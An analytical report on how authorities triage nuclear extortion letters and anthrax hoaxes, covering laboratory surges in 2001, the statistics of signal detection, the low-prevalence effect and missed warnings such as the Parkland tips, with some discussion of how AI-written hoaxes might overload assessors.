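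Garbled physics in a threat letter suggests a hoax, because a writer who doesn't understand how a nuclear bomb works is unlikely to have built one. Correct physics is weaker evidence of a real bomb, because the writer may only have read about it. AI can correct a hoaxer's physics, which removes an easy reason to dismiss the letter, so more hoaxes will look worth investigating.

Losing personal style matters more, especially for finding the sender. The "signature" words that Miron's computer looked for might come from the language model, so letters from unrelated people could appear to match. Using two assessment teams would also offer less protection, since a fluent letter might mislead both for the same reason.

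The details a writer chooses to reveal are harder to disguise than the writing style. The Wilmington extortionist had to mention the containers to be believed, and better prose would not have hidden that few people outside the plant could have known their serial numbers.

The 2023 account in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes the team's detectors, bomb disposal tools and regional units in some detail but doesn't mention AI. Officials disclose little about individual threats, so they could have changed their methods without saying so publicly.

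### Eight letters a year, or eight hundred

Two teams can examine each letter closely when one arrives every six weeks. Ten times as many would mean 80 a year. If the assessors sent NEST out for the same share as before, between an eighth and just under a third, it would conduct roughly 10 to 23 searches a year. That seems manageable for a team that already covers about a dozen big public events a year, such as the Super Bowl.

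A hundredfold increase would bring 800 letters a year, or about two a day. If two teams of five people each spent an hour on every letter, as Los Alamos did for its first assessment of Wilmington, the work would occupy four or five full-time staff. NEST, which had a budget of $260 million in 2023, could still afford that.

The problem would be the number of searches. At the old rates there would be about 100 to 230 a year, and if each took three days, as at Union Oil, at least one would be under way almost all the time. The searchers also have other jobs at the weapons laboratories. To keep the number of searches where it was, assessors would have to reject all but about one letter in 300 to 800 without sending a search team, using fewer clues in the text.

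### Checking for the material

The assessors' strongest remaining evidence is physical. Anyone with a nuclear bomb must have got the uranium or plutonium from somewhere, and a plant can count what it has. An AI agent that broke into a plant's computers might copy genuine serial numbers into a threat, or even alter the records to show a theft, but the containers would still be on their shelves, where a manager could check them in person.

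Such checks aren't perfect. In the late 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed 51 alleged thefts or losses of nuclear material. It attributed 44 to rumours, attempted swindles, other kinds of material or amounts under three grams. In two of the remaining seven cases, officials concluded that the material was buried. American records also can't show what is missing from foreign plants or arsenals. Someone also has to test any vials of harmless powder that hoaxers send.

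Radiation detectors are good at confirming that something is there but much worse at showing that nothing is. In 1986 an international task force warned that NEST would face a "virtually impossible task" if it had to find a shielded weapon hidden in a city. If the chance that a bomb exists is 1 in 1,000 and a search would find it one time in five, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance only to about 1 in 1,250.

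This happened on a large scale after September 11. In October 2001 the CIA told President Bush that, according to a source, terrorists might have a nuclear weapon from the former Soviet Union, possibly on its way to New York. NEST and the FBI drove vans carrying detectors around the city, at first day and night. Their list of warehouses, storage units and other places to check grew to more than 900, and when they reached the end they started again. The search went on for almost four years without a worrying reading. The letter in the Union Oil case had limited the search to one company's property, which took three days.

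## Can checking capacity grow fast enough? The anthrax hoaxes of 2001 and after

An anthrax hoax is much easier to expose than a nuclear one, because a laboratory can usually show within a few days that a powder contains no anthrax, while a search can't easily prove that a city contains no hidden bomb. The problem in 2001 was the number of powders. New York City's public health laboratory, which had received about ten suspicious samples in the previous year, received 3,200 in two months.

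### The hoaxes of the late 1990s

Anthrax is a disease caused by bacteria whose spores can kill people who breathe them in. On 30 October 1998, health clinics in Indiana, Kentucky and Tennessee received letters that claimed to contain anthrax. The Indiana letter turned out to contain none, but in response to it emergency crews kept 31 people at the clinic for about three hours, bagged their clothes and had them shower with soap and dilute bleach in a temporary shelter. All 31 then went to hospital for antibiotics, and some had to shower again there.

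Officials elsewhere did less, according to CDC's *Bioterrorism Alleging Use of Anthrax and Interim Guidelines for Management*, a report from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In Kentucky they recommended showers and antibiotics for only two people. Los Angeles had four anthrax threats in one week that December:

- After a letter reached a business, crews decontaminated 28 people and gave them antibiotics.
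- After a phone call about a government building's ventilation, about 95 people got antibiotics but no showers.
- After a similar call about a building with at least 1,200 people in it, officials sent everyone home to wash and gave out no antibiotics.
- They judged the last threat to have little credibility and treated nobody.

All of these were hoaxes, so the lighter responses did no harm, but that doesn't show they would have been safe after a real release.

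Each hoax was still expensive. Firehouse's *Anthrax Scares*, an article for firefighters, cites an estimate of $500,000 for each of the California incidents. One man in Los Angeles phoned in an anthrax threat to avoid his own bankruptcy hearing. A congressman put the cost of closing the courthouse at $600,000, according to the House Judiciary Committee's hearing record, *Anti-Hoax Terrorism Act of 2001* (2001).

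The FBI soon issued rules to scale back the response. No one had to be quarantined, because anthrax doesn't spread from person to person. People only needed to wash with soap and water unless a test confirmed anthrax, and they didn't need antibiotics while they waited up to 48 hours for the result. If a threatening letter was still sealed, crews only had to package it and tell the FBI.

By 2001 the hoaxes seemed to be declining. The FBI opened 112 biological cases in 1998, 187 in 1999, 115 in 2000, and 67 in the part of 2001 before 11 September.

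### Few of the reports were hoaxes

In autumn 2001, letters containing real anthrax infected 22 people and killed five of them. The attorney general asked Americans to report suspicious mail to the police. By early November, the FBI had responded to more than 7,000 suspicious letters and taken an estimated 29,000 phone calls.

Laboratories ran more than a million tests on about 125,000 samples, according to Trust for America's Health's *Remembering 9/11 and Anthrax*, a collection of officials' recollections. CIDRAP's *Public health leaders cite lessons of 2001 anthrax attacks* (2011) takes a much higher CDC estimate, 350,000 samples and specimens, from the same collection. The higher figure includes specimens from people, but the lower one may too, so the gap is hard to explain.

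Counts of incidents also disagree. An FBI agent told Slate (2012) that there were 50,000 incidents within a year of the first letters. But Hall (2008), in *White Powder Scares Cost Law Enforcement Time, Money*, reported just over 30,000 responses by firefighters and federal agents in seven years, and said nobody kept an official count. The two totals must cover different things, since the seven-year total is smaller than the one-year total.

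Most of these reports came in good faith from people who had found powder. Norfolk, Virginia, spent over $70,000 responding to dozens of scares, none of them deliberate. The Associated Press (2004) reported that leaking mail had disrupted post offices more than 20,000 times since the attacks. The leaked substances included alfredo sauce mix and sand from invitations to a beach wedding.

Officials didn't always distinguish hoaxes from sincere false alarms. When a congressman asked James Jarboe of the FBI how many reports came from people who knew they were false, Jarboe replied that "almost all of them are hoaxes". Earlier in the same hearing, he had said that some callers sincerely thought they had anthrax.

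The U.S. Postal Inspection Service, which investigates crimes involving the mail, counted hoaxes separately. By February 2002 it had recorded 72 hoaxes and more than 1,600 cases of suspicious mail, according to Multichannel Merchant's *On the Scene at MTAC*. If the hoaxes are part of the 1,600, they make up under 5 per cent, close to the share of malicious calls among England's fire false alarms.

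The best figure for hoax letters alone comes from abortion clinics, which had been a target since 1998. The Guttmacher Institute, which studies reproductive health, reports that two waves of false anthrax threats reached more than 500 clinics and women's organisations in the two months after 11 September. The Department of Justice says Clayton Waagner sent hundreds of letters to clinics. The postal inspectors' count of 72 hoaxes is too low to include each of these letters separately, so the inspectors may have counted a whole campaign as one hoax.

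Waagner's letters were a small part of what assessors had to check. A few real anthrax letters and hundreds of known fakes led frightened people to send in tens of thousands of harmless objects. A flood of AI-written threats could have the same effect if it got enough publicity, and assessors would then have to check honest reports as well as hoaxes.

### New York's laboratory

On 12 October 2001, New York's laboratory found anthrax spores in a letter to NBC News that the recipients had at first filed as hate mail. The laboratory had tested about ten samples in the previous year, all of them hoaxes. Two people had handled them in one 400-square-foot room, and had seen no need for a standard method because so few came in.

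While taking samples from the letter, the staff contaminated that room and exposed three of their colleagues to the spores. They therefore lost their usual workspace just as demand rose, and had to ship samples to other laboratories while they set up a new workspace. On the first day of the surge they received 34 samples they considered high priority. The surge lasted another six weeks.

Heller, Bunning and colleagues (2002), in *Laboratory Response to Anthrax Bioterrorism, New York City, 2001*, describe how laboratory staff handled each item. Staff accepted it only from police or other responders. They double-bagged it, sprayed the bag with bleach, entered it in a database and locked it away until somebody was free to open it. Anything that might contain a loose powder then went to a high-containment room, built for work with germs that people can catch by inhaling them. Unwrapping and swabbing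 an item there took 30 to 60 minutes.

A rapid genetic test gave a preliminary answer, and staff tried to grow bacteria from the swab to get a final one. If nothing suspicious grew, they could report a negative result in 24 hours, but if something did, they needed further tests and up to four days. Even a harmless sample required at least 14 procedures on average.

Within a week the laboratory was running day and night with about 75 people on each shift, many of them from the CDC and the military. It expanded from one room to ten laboratories, and the CDC flew in six tons of supplies. Heller and colleagues say the volume of samples rose about 3,000-fold. The laboratory received 3,200 environmental samples (powders, letters and other objects) in two months, which is closer to a 2,000-fold rise from a baseline of ten a year.

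The high-containment room remained the bottleneck. Heller and colleagues report that staff could get only about 40 samples a day through it. Adding people in other rooms couldn't raise that limit. Each sample took 30 to 60 minutes, so 40 samples required 20 to 40 hours of work, and staff must have been examining only one or two at a time. At its peak, the laboratory tested more, 60 to 100 samples a day, probably because some were swabs that it could handle under less strict containment.

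Testing people was much easier. The laboratory received 2,700 nasal swabs in two weeks, and its clinical staff managed with overtime and extra chemicals because they had spare capacity. Planners had expected an attack to bring in patients, but not objects such as coffee tables and suitcases.

Staff gave each item a score out of 11 to decide what to test first. Items that scored 8 or more went to the front of the queue. Most items scored in the middle, and staff tested these in the order they arrived.

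### When urgent samples outnumber the tests

Suppose 100 samples arrive at a laboratory each day and it can test 40. The backlog grows by 60 a day regardless of the order of testing, but the priority score determines which samples wait.

| Urgent samples arriving each day | Daily growth in urgent backlog | Daily growth in other backlog |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 60 |
| 40 | 0 | 60 |
| 60 | 20 | 40 |

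If ten urgent samples arrive each day, staff can test all of them the same day, even after six weeks, when about 2,500 other samples are waiting. If 60 arrive each day, the urgent queue grows too, and staff never get to the other samples. After ten days, the urgent queue contains 200 samples, or five days' work, and a real anthrax letter that arrives then has to wait behind them.

If *N* samples arrive each day and a share *u* of them look urgent, the urgent queue grows only when *u* × *N* is more than 40. If a tenth look urgent, the laboratory can keep up with the urgent samples until total arrivals reach 400 a day. If six-tenths do, that limit falls to about 67. A hoaxer who makes his threats look urgent therefore adds as much to the urgent queue as one who sends six times as many ordinary threats.

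Convincing fake evidence can make a hoax harder to dismiss. In the 1990s, many anthrax hoaxers only phoned or wrote, but others began to send white powder. "Now you actually had a substance that had to be tested," an FBI agent told Slate. Schneier (2005), in *White Powder Anthrax Hoaxes*, describes a powder that was even harder to dismiss. It arrived at the Indonesian embassy in Australia and was positive on an early test, and staff spent twelve hours in quarantine before better tests came back negative. Schneier guesses that the sender planned the false positive, but it may have been luck.

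AI can't put powder in an envelope, so hoaxers still have to fill each letter by hand. But it could supply the details and pictures that give a threat sent by phone or email a high score. Raising the threshold from 8 points to 9 would help only if real threats tended to score higher than fakes. A score would be harder to inflate if most of its points came from corroboration, such as an employee at the same address with symptoms of anthrax.

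### Illinois and Maine

In Illinois, the FBI decided whether each incident was credible before the state's laboratories accepted a sample, much as assessors do with nuclear extortion letters. Even with this screening, the laboratories processed 1,496 environmental samples between October and December 2001, and none contained anthrax, Dworkin, Ma and Golash report in *Fear of Bioterrorism and Implications for Public Health Preparedness*.

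Worried people sent in a frozen dinner, a telephone, coffee creamer and powder from doughnuts. One woman intercepted a letter from her husband's lover and submitted it, unopened, as suspicious mail. Screening evidently let many harmless items through, perhaps because no agent wanted to be the one who turned away a real attack.

On 29 October the attorney general and the director of the FBI told the country to be on "highest alert". In the next two weeks the Illinois laboratories received 45 per cent of their samples for those 12 weeks, or about 48 a day. The announcement very likely contributed to the rise, though news of new anthrax cases may explain part of it. The laboratories trained more staff and extended their hours but still fell behind. They then sorted samples by urgency. People waiting for results kept asking for updates, and answering them left staff less time for testing.

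Maine had a smaller version of the same problem. Its laboratory had handled 407 incidents when the Bangor Daily News published *Maine police, crime lab taxed by anthrax alarms*, and had rejected 51 samples because they contained too little material to test, or none. None of its more than 350 tests found anthrax. Staff worked up to 70 hours a week, and the laboratory's director estimated the extra expense at $100,000, or a little under $300 a test.

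That sum leaves out what other people spent. An officer in the town of Machias drove a sample 160 miles to the laboratory in the town's only police car, which left the town without one for at least six hours.

### What a response costs

Testing was a small part of what a hoax cost. The FBI (2001) listed the losses from several alleged hoaxes in autumn 2001, and the Southeast Missourian reported the government's figure for the cost of an evacuation in Connecticut. Slate reported on Richard Goyette, who lost $65,000 when his bank collapsed in 2008 and took revenge by sending letters, most containing ant killer, to 64 addresses. A judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison and ordered him to repay about $88,000 to fire departments and other responders.

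| Incident | Reported cost | Main expense |
|---|---|---|
| One anthrax test in Maine, 2001 | $100 to over $200 | Laboratory work |
| Goyette's 64 letters, 2008 | About $88,000, or $1,400 a letter | Fire and hazardous materials crews |
| Letter that emptied a mail centre, 2001 | Over $36,550 | Lost revenue |
| Californian threats, 1998 | About $500,000 each | Emergency response |
| Letter to a Home Depot shop, 2001 | Over $1 million | Lost revenue |
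| Powder on a desk in a Connecticut state office, 2001 | $1.5 million | Two-day evacuation |

These figures are not strictly comparable, and some come from prosecutors, who had reason to stress the damage. Still, closing a large building evidently costs thousands of times more than testing the powder. A bigger laboratory shortens the wait for a result, but an authority that wants to save money should first consider who has to leave the building during that wait.

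### Rules that cut the load

The FBI's early rules aimed at that, but one relied on a mistaken assumption. It said crews didn't need to evacuate anyone for a sealed letter, because experts thought spores inside it could do no harm. In 2001, spores escaped from sealed envelopes as they passed through sorting machines. Officials assured New Jersey's health department that a sealed letter was no danger, even as two local doctors were reporting unexplained skin infections in postal workers. Two workers at a sorting centre in Washington died. Any rule that limits the response depends on a belief about what a real attack would look like, and nobody had seen one when the FBI wrote its rules.

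The rules that followed divided the work more carefully. The police or fire service deals with most unexplained powder locally. *Comparing Electronic News Media Reports of Potential Bioterrorism-Related Incidents*, by Fajardo, Posid and colleagues, reports that the FBI steps in when there is a threatening note or another sign of a crime. Crews can test a powder on the spot and calm most fears within hours, but a laboratory then takes two or three days to rule out a hazard completely. Laboratory staff check only for a short list of dangerous agents instead of trying to identify the powder, which saves them a good deal of work.

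Field tests don't reassure everybody. An FBI agent told Slate that victims take almost no comfort from hearing that the powder is 98 per cent certain to be baking soda. Some people develop itching or shortness of breath while they wait, and some take antibiotics they don't need.

Testing capacity also grew. In August 1999 the CDC had started its Laboratory Response Network, which links laboratories able to test for such agents. More than 85 state health laboratories belonged to it in November 2001, and some ten years later it had about 150 members. In 2003, Florida's laboratory in Miami took two weeks to test 6,500 samples from the contaminated offices where the first victim had worked. It tested about 460 a day, compared with 40 in New York's high-containment room. But the Miami staff knew what was coming and where it came from, so they could work much faster than people opening parcels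 from unknown senders.

The Postal Service had also put $384 million into emergency preparedness by the spring of 2004, according to Government Executive's *False Alarms* (2004), and detectors now check for biological agents in every mail processing facility.

Congress didn't pass a law against this kind of hoax until 2004. Before then, prosecutors mostly relied on laws against threats, which cover what a person says he is going to do, but a note that reads "Smile, you have been exposed to anthrax" describes something that has supposedly already happened. James Reynolds of the Justice Department told the 2001 hearing that he hoped a few prosecutions would frighten people enough that a new law would not need to be used regularly.

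That hope was too optimistic. In roughly the first nine months of 2008, courts convicted several dozen people under hoax and terrorism laws, according to Hall. One FBI agent told Slate that punishment had been "a significant deterrent", but nobody at the FBI would say clearly whether it was reducing the number of hoaxes. The prospect of punishment even attracted a few people. Some state prisoners sent white powder hoping a federal charge would get them into a more comfortable federal prison. A 19-year-old in Miami was sentenced to three years for putting envelopes of powder on 30 windscreens, which he did because he thought jail would help his rap career.

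### What happened to the numbers

The surge in New York ended after about six weeks. In the months that followed, the laboratory received about five suspicious samples a week, far below the peak but still about 26 times the rate before the attacks. National figures suggest a similar pattern, though each agency counts something different.

| Period | Incidents | Total | Rough yearly rate | Source |
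|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2000 | Biological cases opened by the FBI | 414 | 138 | House Judiciary Committee |
| January 2007–August 2008 | Biological incidents the FBI looked into | Over 900 | 540 | Hall |
| June 2009–May 2011 | White powder reports to the FBI | 384 | 192 | Fajardo and colleagues |
| Late 2001–March 2004 | Disruptions at post offices | Over 20,000 | 8,000 | Associated Press |
| Year to October 2008 | Responses by postal inspectors | 2,893 | 2,893 | Hall |

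Post offices had roughly a third as many incidents in 2008 as in the years just after the attacks. The FBI's yearly rate was about four times its old level in 2007 and 2008. It then apparently fell, but the last FBI figure covers only white powder incidents, while the earlier ones cover all biological incidents. Slate put the national total in 2012 at more than 800 white powder incidents a year. Few of those led to a federal investigation, but the incidents took up nearly 60 per cent of the time of the FBI's weapons of mass destruction directorate.

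The 2004 law can't explain the main decline, because New York was already getting very few samples by 2002. Most of the 2001 reports came from frightened people, who stopped being suspicious of harmless things like doughnuts once the attacks ended. The rules probably did more to make each response cheaper than to reduce the number of hoaxes, which seem to follow people's grievances. The FBI saw waves of white powder letters around the 2009 stimulus package and the 2010 health care debate, and angry taxpayers send some every spring.

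A flood of AI-written threats might last much longer than six weeks, since it wouldn't depend on the public staying afraid. It could also reach every city at once, which would make it harder for cities to get outside help. In 2001, New York relied on teams from the CDC and the military, and a single military laboratory received more than 5,000 samples as state laboratories became overwhelmed, according to DVIDS's *AFIP Scientists Perform 10,000 Tests to Help Stem Anthrax Crisis*.

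Extra capacity is also hard to keep when nothing happens. The Association of Public Health Laboratories' *Ten Years After Anthrax Attacks, Public Health Laboratory System Eroding* (2011) warned that funding cuts were weakening the network. The official in charge of New York's laboratory said that by then it could no longer pay for maintenance contracts on equipment bought with federal grants.

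## Do people miss the real threat after many false ones?

More laboratories help only if someone first decides a letter is worth testing. In September 2001, staff at NBC News in New York put a letter containing real anthrax in a file of hate mail, and then reported a later, harmless letter to the FBI.

### The letter in the hate-mail file

The real letter was postmarked Trenton, New Jersey, on 18 September and contained something sandy. The other was postmarked St Petersburg, Florida, two days later and contained a white powder, according to PBS NewsHour's *Five Exposed to Anthrax in New York From NBC Letter* (2001). Time's *Deadly Delivery* reports that the woman who opened the real letter threw the "sand" away and passed the letter to the newsreader Tom Brokaw's assistant, who filed it. When the white powder arrived on 25 September, NBC called the FBI.

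Dawn reported that agents collected the powder a day later but left it untested for two weeks. Meanwhile, the assistant developed a sore on her chest. On 12 October a skin test showed she had anthrax, and a CDC official called the letter with the white powder the most likely source, according to the Southeast Missourian (2001). The powder then tested negative, but a co-worker remembered the first letter, and tests found spores in it.

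Officials at first thought the sore had appeared three days after the second letter was opened, which made the wrong letter look plausible. CDC's *Investigation of Anthrax Associated with Intentional Exposure* (2001) says the sore appeared on 25 September, the day that letter was opened, and that skin anthrax takes 1 to 12 days to show, so the correct date would have cast doubt on the letter.

In the laboratory's own paper, Heller and colleagues say that the real letter reached the company before the harmless one, and that somebody "inadvertently" put it in the hate-mail file. They don't say how long it stayed there, and they don't blame hoaxes. The letter tested positive 24 days after it was postmarked, so it probably spent about three weeks in the file at most.

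Ordinary filing seems to have caused most of that delay. Health officials didn't report the first anthrax case of that autumn until 4 October, so in September nobody at NBC had a reason to look for spores. A newsroom that gets a lot of abusive mail may well learn to file it without much thought, which would be a mild case of ignoring threats because earlier ones came to nothing, but it is a guess that this happened at NBC.

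The harmless letter did send investigators to the wrong envelope. It probably delayed them little, because without it they would have had no letter from NBC until the diagnosis. Testing the powder promptly would have produced a negative result in September, and might have reassured everybody. The head of the FBI's New York office said it had investigated dozens of suspicious substances since 11 September, and that agents had been unable to reach the assistant for two or three days. Dangerous mail can evidently go unnoticed without a hoax, too. Another real letter lay unopened at the New York Post until 19 October and gave three employees skin anthrax, according to The Nation's *The Anthrax Fumble*.

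### Why a careful assessor misses more

Even an assessor who never gets tired or bored should miss a larger share of real threats as hoaxes multiply. Signal detection theory explains why. It distinguishes an assessor's sensitivity, which is how well she can tell real threats from hoaxes, from her threshold (or criterion), which is how much evidence she wants before she acts.

Suppose an assessor gives each threat a score for how serious it seems. Hoaxes average 0 and real threats average a higher number, *d′*, but both vary around their averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so some hoaxes outscore some real threats. The number *d′* is her sensitivity. If a share *p* of all threats are real, a wasted response costs *C* and a miss costs *L*, she should act only when the score is at least β times as likely to come from a real threat as from a hoax, where

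β = ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*C* / *L*).

The score at which this happens is

*k* = *d′*/2 + (ln β) / *d′*.

As *p* falls, β rises, and so does the best threshold *k*. For example, suppose *d′* is 2 and a miss is 100 times as bad as a wasted response.

| Hoaxes for each real threat | Best threshold | Hoaxes that get a response | Real threats missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.15 | 56% | 2% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 16% | 16% |
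| 1,000 | 2.15 | 1.6% | 56% |
| 10,000 | 3.30 | 0.05% | 90% |

Her sensitivity is the same in every row. With 100 hoaxes for each real threat, she responds to about 16 of the hoaxes and catches 84 per cent of the real threats. With 1,000 hoaxes, she still responds to about 16 but catches only 44 per cent of the real threats. If she left her threshold at 1, she would still catch 84 per cent, but she would respond to about 160 hoaxes for each real threat.

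If a miss were 10,000 times as bad as a wasted response, she should keep the threshold at 1 even with 10,000 hoaxes for each real threat. A nuclear threat can therefore deserve a response at odds so low that a school bomb threat would seem negligible. Better fakes do damage in a different way, by lowering *d′*. If *d′* fell from 2 to 1, she would miss 31 per cent of real threats instead of 16 per cent when there were 100 hoaxes for each real one. With 1,000 hoaxes for each, she would miss 96 per cent.

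When the miss rate rises, assessors may be making the best use of poor evidence rather than becoming careless. In that case, telling them to concentrate wouldn't help much, but better evidence and a response that takes fewer resources would.

### Rare targets in the laboratory

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues used a simulated version of airport baggage screening to test how people search for rare things. Volunteers looked at each image and said whether it contained a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, they missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did.

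Much of that increase may be sensible. If the volunteers had started with a 7 per cent rate of both kinds of error and considered them equally bad, they should have missed about half of the rare targets under the formula above, but they missed fewer. A baggage screener, however, should treat a missed gun as worse than an unnecessary bag search, and the worry is that professionals also drift towards saying no.

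Radiologists apparently miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the images showed cancer. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 per cent of the same cancers in the session. The six presumably knew the session was a test, which may have made them more careful, so rarity might not explain the whole gap.

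*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest summary, pooling 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets hardly changed. Professionals were no less affected than novices. The true shift may be somewhat smaller, because the smaller studies reported the largest effects, a common sign of publication bias. The analysis also left out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because of missing data.

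Telling people after each image whether they were right made the shift larger, because when targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing there, and people learn to expect nothing. Without feedback, people in some sorting tasks do the opposite and start to count borderline cases as members of a category as examples of it become rarer.

Most remedies have been disappointing. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven, including making people work in pairs and forcing them to slow down. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials with many targets and feedback between long stretches with few targets and no feedback. It also produced more false alarms, as would be expected if it lowered people's threshold for reporting a target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that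 planting known cancers among the images was no better than having a second person read them. Rewards for finding rare targets help somewhat, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that rarity mattered more than reward.

There is also some dispute about the cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared either 10 or 50 per cent of the time, and they attribute most of the misses to wandering attention. This can be hard to distinguish from a higher threshold, because someone who daydreams and presses "no" out of habit also makes fewer false alarms and more misses. The cause matters in practice because shorter shifts might prevent daydreaming but wouldn't change the reasoning of an alert person who rightly expects a hoax.

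### Crying wolf outside the laboratory

These volunteers were looking for something rare, but nobody had misled them. In a "cry wolf" effect, people stop trusting a source of warnings because its earlier warnings were false. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied this in experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told his volunteers that they were about to receive an electric shock, cancelled it, and later threatened them again. Their heart rates and other signs of fear tended to rise less the second time. This shows that a false alarm can make the next threat less frightening. But his volunteers had no way to protect themselves, so the experiments don't show that they would have ignored a warning they could act on.

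Tornado warnings are a better test, because people can take shelter and about three-quarters of American warnings are false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed an estimated 12 to 29 per cent more people, after allowing for storm strength and other differences.

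Later studies have produced conflicting evidence on whether false alarms change what people do. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found no such relationship. In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), volunteers decided whether to salt a town's roads after receiving advice from a computer program. Very high false alarm rates led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly did not significantly change whether people followed the advice.

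Both surveys found that people's impressions of the local false alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate. This is a problem for the cry-wolf explanation, because people seem unlikely to lose trust over a rate they haven't noticed. They might react to particular false alarms without tracking the rate, or counties with many false alarms might differ in some other way that makes tornadoes deadlier. The effect is probably real at very high false alarm rates, but it seems weaker and less consistent than the fable suggests. People may also forgive forecasters' honest mistakes more readily than hoaxes.

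There is little evidence from hoaxes themselves. SN&R's *Anthrax sample* describes how a writer at a newspaper in Sacramento, California, twice opened packages labelled as anthrax from the same local hoaxer. The first package emptied the offices for more than an hour while police, firefighters and the FBI investigated. The second time, the writer "barely left my desk", and the police, who had already gone to half a dozen similar calls that day, saw no need for a big alarm either. They were right, and had good reason to be calm because they recognised the sender's work, but the same calm would have helped a poisoner who copied his packaging.

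The most direct evidence about professionals comes from the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts* (2020). In October 2016 the FBI's counterterrorism division reviewed how field offices assessed possible terrorists. It found that the offices had "experienced investigative desensitization" because so many reports were hoaxes, unfounded or malicious accusations, or concerned people with mental health problems. This is consistent with hoaxes dulling assessors' attention, but the audit doesn't measure the desensitisation or separate the effect of hoaxes from that of the other causes.

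A wider FBI review then found that 6 per cent of the assessments closed between 2014 and 2016 needed more work, for instance because agents had not interviewed the subject or had checked too few databases. Field offices did nothing about nearly 40 per cent of these cases for 18 months after learning of the problem. Tired agents might well skip an interview, but hoaxes can't explain the lapses in oversight. The Inspector General also found that headquarters had issued rules on interviews and database checks in 2015 without making sure that offices followed them. One manager whose job was to sample closed cases for mistakes picked "easy" ones.

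### Beirut, 1983

On 23 October 1983 a suicide bomber drove a truck into a building at Beirut airport where American marines were sleeping, and killed 241 servicemen. A Defense Department commission under Admiral Robert Long counted more than 100 intelligence reports from May to November that year that warned of car bombs. Few had much detail about how or when an attack would happen.

That sounds like a classic case of crying wolf, and volume did make it hard to pick out the day of the attack. No commander could treat each of 100 vague warnings as news. (The reports weren't necessarily hoaxes, either. Some may have described real plans that nobody carried out.)

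The many warnings made the timing of the attack harder to guess, but the marines didn't need to know the day to protect their building. A car bomb had destroyed part of the American embassy in Beirut that April, so the danger was obvious, and 100 warnings of car bombs should have strengthened the case for barriers that worked every day. The commission criticised the decision to house about 350 people in one building, and found that sentries were carrying unloaded weapons. It also said the marines' commander lacked intelligence support suited to his needs, so he had plenty of reports but too little help interpreting them.

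### Two tips about Parkland

The FBI's failure before the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, is better documented. On 14 February 2018 a former pupil, Nikolas Cruz, killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School. The FBI had received two tips about him.

The first tip came in September 2017 from a man in Mississippi, after someone using the name "nikolas cruz" commented on one of his YouTube videos that he was going to be "a professional school shooter". An FBI agent and a local officer interviewed the man a week later and searched databases, but closed the case on 11 October because they couldn't identify the writer. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Chairmen Gowdy and Goodlatte Release Key Takeaways from FBI Briefing* (2018), the agents could have sought YouTube's help but thought local federal prosecutors were unlikely to agree.

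The second tip was much more detailed. On 5 January 2018, a friend of the Cruz family called the FBI's national tip line and spoke for more than 13 minutes. She said that Cruz had bought several guns, had threatened his mother with a rifle, was mutilating small animals and wanted to kill people. She said she feared he might shoot up a school. The operator searched the FBI's records, found the earlier case, and talked to a supervisor. They closed the matter without telling any field office.

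According to *Statement of David Bowdich* (2018), the deputy director's testimony to the Senate, the FBI's tip line handled about 765,000 calls and 735,000 emails in 2017 with just over 160 staff. If each of them worked 230 eight-hour shifts a year, that is about 41 tips a shift, or one every 12 minutes. The January call took longer than that. Pacific Standard's *Parkland Exposed Major Flaws in the FBI’s Tip Line* cites a Florida newspaper's finding that the office prized speed. An operator in that position has a reason to close a case quickly, even if she has nothing against the caller.

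Still, the hundreds of other tips are a poor explanation for what happened next, because the operator listened to this one and connected it to the one piece of information that made it more alarming. The House committee reports that she asked none of the standard probing questions, and that nobody kept a record of her conversation with the supervisor. She later told investigators that the supervisor had dismissed the tip as having "no lead value", but the supervisor disputed this.

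The local sheriff's office, which received far fewer tips than the FBI, reportedly made a similar mistake. It had received a warning that Cruz might be a "school shooter in the making", but deputies didn't report it, according to MPR News' *After mishandling Parkland shooter tip, FBI answers questions from Congress* (2018).

The formula for the best threshold also suggests that the FBI was wrong not to pass on the tip. Sending it to the Miami office or calling the police in Parkland would have taken a few minutes, and when *C* is that small, the threshold should be very low, however rare school shooters are. The operator and her supervisor seem to have considered whether the tip justified an investigation, though they only had to decide whether to make a phone call.

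Afterwards the FBI planned to add 50 staff and 12 supervising agents to the tip line and a second tier of review for tips. Since January 2019 its field offices have had to assess any reported threat to life and act on it within 24 hours. This lowered the threshold for acting on a tip, and some agents complained that they now had to chase "pointless tips". The workload also rose because the public sent in more tips after the shooting. None of the inquiries gives the number of tips that were hoaxes.

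### Dispatchers who must respond

Experience doesn't seem to protect people from the effects of rarity. Police who respond to a hoax at a school learn within minutes that the call was false, and that kind of feedback makes the effects worse. Tip-line operators, however, may never learn what became of a tip.

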